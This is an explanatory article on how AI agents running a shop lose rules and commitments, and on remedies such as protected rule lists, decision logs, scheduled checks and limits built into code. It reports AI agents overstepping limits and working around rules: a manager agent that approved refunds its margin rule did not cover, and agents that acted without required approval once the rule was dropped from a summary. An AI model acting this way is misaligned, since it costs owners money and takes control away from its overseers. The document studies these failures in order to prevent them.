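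A refund or credit gives up all the revenue from a sale, while a discount gives up only part of it, so one full refund on a $20 item loses as much revenue as four 25% discounts on it. Cash's margin rule covered prices but not refunds, so Cash could keep approving refunds without breaking its own rule. However, the refund counts may exaggerate the loss. Refunding an order that never arrived keeps a promise, and Anthropic was also opening more machines, which would raise the number of refunds even if the agents became no more generous. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the refunds the shop owed.

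Refusing one request in nine can't by itself cut discounts by 80%. Most of the drop must have come from fewer requests reaching Cash, either because the shopkeeper proposed fewer discounts or because customers asked for fewer. The approval rule may have discouraged the shopkeeper from asking, but Anthropic's better prompts may have done so too.

Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as the phase went on, but Anthropic thinks the business may have started making money despite Cash. Cash and the shopkeeper sometimes exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence", until Anthropic gave them firmer prompts. A third agent, Clothius, which designed and ordered custom merchandise, was more successful, partly, Anthropic thinks, because its work was clearly separated from the shopkeeper's.

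### Why no single change can take the credit

Anthropic's chart of the shop's results marks when the customer database was added and when machines opened in New York and London. The results after each mark also reflect other changes by then, including changes in the model, the prompts and customers' interest in deals. Anthropic says it kept adjusting the set-up throughout, with no clean break between the phases.

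Even careful records of the dates might not show which remedy helped, because remedies can depend on one another. Suppose that the customer database is useless alone because the agent never opens it, and that an instruction to check each customer's history is useless alone because there is no history to check, but that together they prevent 20 bad quotes a month. Neither change gets any credit if we judge it by what happens when Anthropic adds it alone, but each gets credit for all 20 if we judge it by what happens when Anthropic removes it and keeps the other.

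Testing the changes in separate runs would show which work alone and which need others. Testing six changes in every combination takes 64 set-ups, each run several times because agents' results vary. This comparison is hard to make in a real office, which has only one shop, with customers who learn from month to month. Researchers can make it in simulations and benchmarks, though these leave out much of what makes a shop difficult.

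### Protecting the record

An agent is less likely to lose a rule if the scaffolding keeps it out of the text that a model summarises. *Governance Decay* tested this with seven models and nine rules, such as a ban on purchases above $100 or on emails to people outside the company. While the rule was in the context, no model broke it. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of sessions. When the scaffolding put the rule back after every compaction, no model broke it in any of the 189 sessions. The protected text took up about 47 tokens.

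The paper also delivered the same policies to three of the models through different channels before compacting the history:

| Where the policy stood | Rise in violations after compaction |
|---|---|
| System prompt | 0 points |
| A tool's output | 33 points |
| An entry from the agent's memory | 45 points |
| A standing instruction from the user | 50 points |

These results come from plain requests, where nobody argued with the agent or asked twice. They show that a protected rule stays in the agent's context, but not that the agent will uphold it under pressure. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents similarly overstepped their limits in 87% of cases when the compacted context omitted the rule and in none when it kept the rule. In one example, the agent had to restore a failing service but wait for the release owner's approval, and the summary kept only the goal of restoring the service.

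Wang and colleagues used a small language model to pick out the sentences to protect. It reads each of the user's messages, copies out any standing rule and adds the list to the summary. The list contained over 90% of the rules in all three of their test settings. With the list, models chose the option that complied with the rule 93 to 96% of the time, against about 54% with the summary alone, which is close to guessing because there were only two options. Telling the summarising model to look out for such rules helped much less. In long chat histories, this preserved under 40% of the rules, while the separate list held 90%.

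The extractor reads only what users write, so it would miss "no more discount codes" because the shopkeeper agent wrote it. A version for commitments would have to read the agent's outgoing messages. It would also have the harder task of distinguishing a promise like "I'll refund you on Friday" from a similar-looking reply like "I'll see what I can do," and it would need to strike out promises the agent had kept or revised.

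Changing the model that writes the summary can help too. In the coding tests by Salle and colleagues, GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules against cheating, while Claude Opus 4.6's omitted 0.51. *Governance Decay* swapped summaries between models and found that GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of sessions when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from those written by DeepSeek's model. An agent that follows its rules may therefore do so because it writes good summaries.

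Saving an agent's full history helps less than one might expect. Salle and colleagues compared five ways of compacting a history, one of which also saved the full history to a file and told the agent where to find it. No method beat the ordinary summary on task scores. In tests that asked agents to replicate research papers, the saved file made little difference to the two models with million-token windows, while GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The size of that fall is uncertain because each set-up had only two runs per task. The comparison scored the agents' finished work, not whether they kept to rules, but a saved history helps only if the agent opens it.

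### Files that an agent reads first

Anthropic's engineers have dealt with lost records by making each session start from the same files. Their coding agents had lost their memory between sessions and then duplicated work or declared projects complete too early. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* summarises the approach, which Anthropic published in November 2025. An initialising agent sets up the project's records once, and a coding agent then advances the project a little in each session.

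The records include a list of features, a progress file and flags that show whether each feature passes its tests, according to AI Engineer, which runs conferences for people who build such systems. Anthropic's team kept the feature list in JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite it in that format. The test flags matter most for commitments because they depend on a check, not on the agent's own judgment that it has finished. A shop could mark a refund as paid only when the payment system confirms it. ZenML reports that the approach produced production-quality web applications, but it describes one success and doesn't compare it with agents working without the files.

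Recording the reason alongside a decision should help an agent tell a considered choice from a temporary one. The closest test comes from Bei and colleagues, whose system, Pro-Memory, links each pending intention to the messages that prompted it. When they replaced the linked messages with a similar amount of recent text, Claude Haiku 4.5's F1 score on the simulated week of delayed tasks fell by 8.45 points, and its rate of wrong actions more than doubled. The linked messages contained instructions rather than reasons, so the result supports decision logs only by analogy.

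A log can also mislead. *Memex(RL) and the Memory We Already Run* (2026) describes how a business that sells Japanese calligraphy runs about a dozen AI roles alongside one person. One role's working notes had filled up with confident summaries that led new sessions to skip the real records. The business emptied the file, but each new session then lacked the context it needed, so the business now favours keeping verified facts and an index of where the details are. The post bases this partly on a research system, Memex(RL), that raised success on simulated household tasks from 24.2% to 85.6%. Memex(RL) involves training the model to manage its memory, which a small business using a commercial model can't do.

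### Reminders and scheduled checks

Liu and Gabriel tested several kinds of reminder in their simulated week. In one set-up, the agent carried a list of pending tasks. In another, it could switch on a regular nudge to check its sources of information, and in two more, the software sent the nudge at fixed intervals. The gain from optional nudges comes mostly from one small model, Qwen3-8B, whose score rose from 42.0% to 71.9%, so the table also gives the averages without it.

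| Set-up | Average F1, eight models | Average F1 without Qwen3-8B | Wrong actions, eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 60.0% | 62.6% | 199 |
| List of pending tasks | 62.8% | 65.0% | 134 |
| Nudges the agent may switch on | 65.1% | 64.1% | 178 |
| Nudge every 60 minutes | 56.6% | 58.6% | 422 |
| Nudge every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 60.4% | 489 |

The half-hourly nudges helped agents find tasks. Agents completed 60.4% of the tasks that required checking the clock, compared with 54.7% with optional nudges. But an agent told every half hour that something may be due tends to conclude that something is due. In a shop, it could then refund a deposit twice or chase a supplier who has already delivered.

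These nudges only prompted the agent to look around. A reminder that names the customer, date and amount would leave the agent far less to judge, but neither Liu and Gabriel nor Anthropic measured the effect of such reminders separately.

Pro-Memory checks each new event against the agent's pending intentions. It can also wait or seek more information, and it deletes a one-off intention once the agent has acted on it. In one example from Bei and colleagues, a user plans a call to an insurance desk and later cancels it. Two other memory systems proposed the call too early, and one proposed it again after the cancellation, because the stored plan resembled what was happening. Pro-Memory waited, then dropped the plan after the user cancelled the call.

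With Haiku 4.5, ordinary retrieval made the agent act more but barely improved its results. Its F1 score rose from 45.6% to 47.9%, while its wrong actions rose from 46 to 60 in a week of 80 steps. Pro-Memory reached 73.2% with 6 wrong actions. Part of its advantage may not carry over to a shop, because in the Claude runs it also learned from the benchmark's scorer after each simulated day. In the GPT-4o runs on this benchmark, which didn't include that feedback, Pro-Memory scored 70.1%, compared with 47.8% for no memory system, but it beat the best rival by only one point.

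Noticing a date doesn't require intelligence, so a scheduled program could do it for the agent. On 24 March, the program could read the furniture shop's order records, find that the lamp hasn't arrived, and start the agent with a message naming who is owed the deposit. It could also watch a delivery portal, which is the task unaided agents do worst. The program can only check what the agent has entered, so the shop would also need a form that requires a date and an amount whenever the agent makes a promise.

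### Procedures and second opinions

The calligraphy business reports that its AI roles sometimes asserted things from memory even when their context included an instruction to search first. In its tests, a rule placed deep in a long context had no detectable effect, but the same rule helped a lot when placed close to the decision. The company measured only its own system, but its results agree with the evidence on long contexts. It prefers "mechanical gates" (steps the software prevents an agent from skipping) to better-worded reminders.

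Anthropic's forced checks were a weaker kind of procedure because they depended on the agent following its prompt. A stronger version would build the check into the tool. The function that sends a quote could run only after the agent had attached a supplier's price and delivery date from that day.

Approval by a second agent works only if that agent makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the shopkeeper wrongly gives in to one customer in five, and a manager misses one in five of those errors for unrelated reasons. Then only 4% of cases go wrong. If the manager believes the same false stories, the figure stays near 20%. Cash ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and received its requests through the shopkeeper.

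Adding agents can make performance worse. Liu and Gabriel had a coordinator direct three specialist agents. The specialists looked up information 1,661 times across the eight models, compared with 106 times for single agents, but the average F1 score fell from 60.0% to 45.2%. Liu and Gabriel then recalculated the results as if an action required a unanimous vote, which should have removed rash actions. Only 47.3% of the actions that passed the vote were correct, compared with 66.7% for an agent working alone. The specialists' task was to notice what was due, not to resist pressure, so this is only indirect evidence about managers like Cash.

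Anthropic has had better results from separating roles in another system, where different agents plan, produce and evaluate (InfoQ, 2026). Its engineers found that this helped with subjective judgements, though people still had to set the evaluator's standards at the start and check its quality. Cash had revenue and margin targets, but Anthropic doesn't describe anyone calibrating Cash's refund decisions in this way.

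Builders may also keep a remedy after the model no longer needs it. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, scaffolding reflects assumptions about what a model can't do alone, and these become outdated as models improve. Its example is a measure that cleared the context of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to finish tasks early as its context window filled up. Forced checks and nudges also need occasional review, because a model that already checks prices gains nothing from a second check and may act wrongly on a needless nudge. A shop can test which remedies are still needed by removing them one at a time in simulation.

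### Limits in code

Software can also make it impossible for the agent to carry out a forbidden action. *The Missing Boundary* points out that losing the rule then causes no outside harm. The other remedies all leave the agent able to break the rule.

In Project Vend, Anthropic gave the shopkeeper agent no payment interface, so it always had to check with a person before making a purchase. The inventory system showed the agent what each item had cost, but Anthropic describes no similar limit on selling, such as a checkout that refused prices below cost. There is therefore no measurement of how much money a price floor would have saved the shop.

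A program is also better at arithmetic. One of Cash's messages listed the shop's revenue target as $15,000, its revenue so far as $2,649.20 and the remaining gap as $12,287.25, when the gap was actually $12,350.80. The error was harmless, but a similar one in calculating a margin could lead an agent to approve a sale at a loss.

A price floor prevents losses on each sale, but it doesn't enforce a policy against discounts. Suppose a drink costs the shop $1.50 and sells for $2.50, with a floor 20% above cost, or $1.80. A 25% discount brings the price to $1.88, so the checkout allows it. For special orders such as tungsten cubes, the shop may not know the cost until it has a supplier's quote, so the checkout would have to block the sale until the agent entered one.

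### One policy in three forms

The shopkeeper's plan to end discount codes could have been a note, a rule that the scaffolding loads at every step, or a limit at the checkout. Suppose that 20 customers ask for a code in a month. The agent refuses one request in five without any record of the policy (*c* = 0.2) and nine in ten with the policy in its context (*u* = 0.9). It consults its notes for half of the requests (*r* = 0.5). These values are invented, but the comparison would look similar with others.

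| Form of the policy | Codes the agent offers | Codes that lower a price |
|---|---|---|
| Note | 9 | 9 |
| Rule loaded at every step | 2 | 2 |
| Note, with codes blocked at the checkout | 9 | 0 |
| Loaded rule, with codes blocked at the checkout | 2 | 0 |

The note survives compaction and can hold a full account, including the employee's point that nearly all the customers worked for Anthropic. But it prevents a lapse only if the agent opens it, and if it arrives as a tool result, the agent may give it less weight than the customer's request. It would be most useful afterwards, to an investigator checking whether the agent had recorded its decision.

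Loading the rule at every step means the agent doesn't have to search for it, and a new model that took over the shop would see it from the first message. The agent may still break the rule if it finds a customer's story convincing, or hand out refunds instead. The shop can't load every decision this way, because the rules would compete for the model's attention, even though a hundred rules as long as those in *Governance Decay* would take up only about 4,700 tokens. The shop must also decide who can edit the list. If the agent can, a persistent customer may persuade it to delete the rule.

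The checkout limit works even if the agent has forgotten the policy or a customer has persuaded it to make an exception. It doesn't stop the agent from lowering the list price, giving the item away or granting store credit, and Cash's record suggests that a lenient agent will do these things instead. The limit also blocks discount codes that the shop should issue, such as compensation for a damaged delivery.

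In the third row of the table, the agent forgets the shop's policy and gives nine customers codes that the checkout then rejects. The limit saves the owner some money, but the customers have been misled. The shop can avoid this by placing the limit earlier, in the tool that creates the codes. When the agent tries to create one, the tool rejects the request and returns the policy, its date and its reason. The agent then has the rule in its context before it has promised the customer anything. If only the owner can lift the limit, an agent with a good case for a sale has to ask the owner openly.
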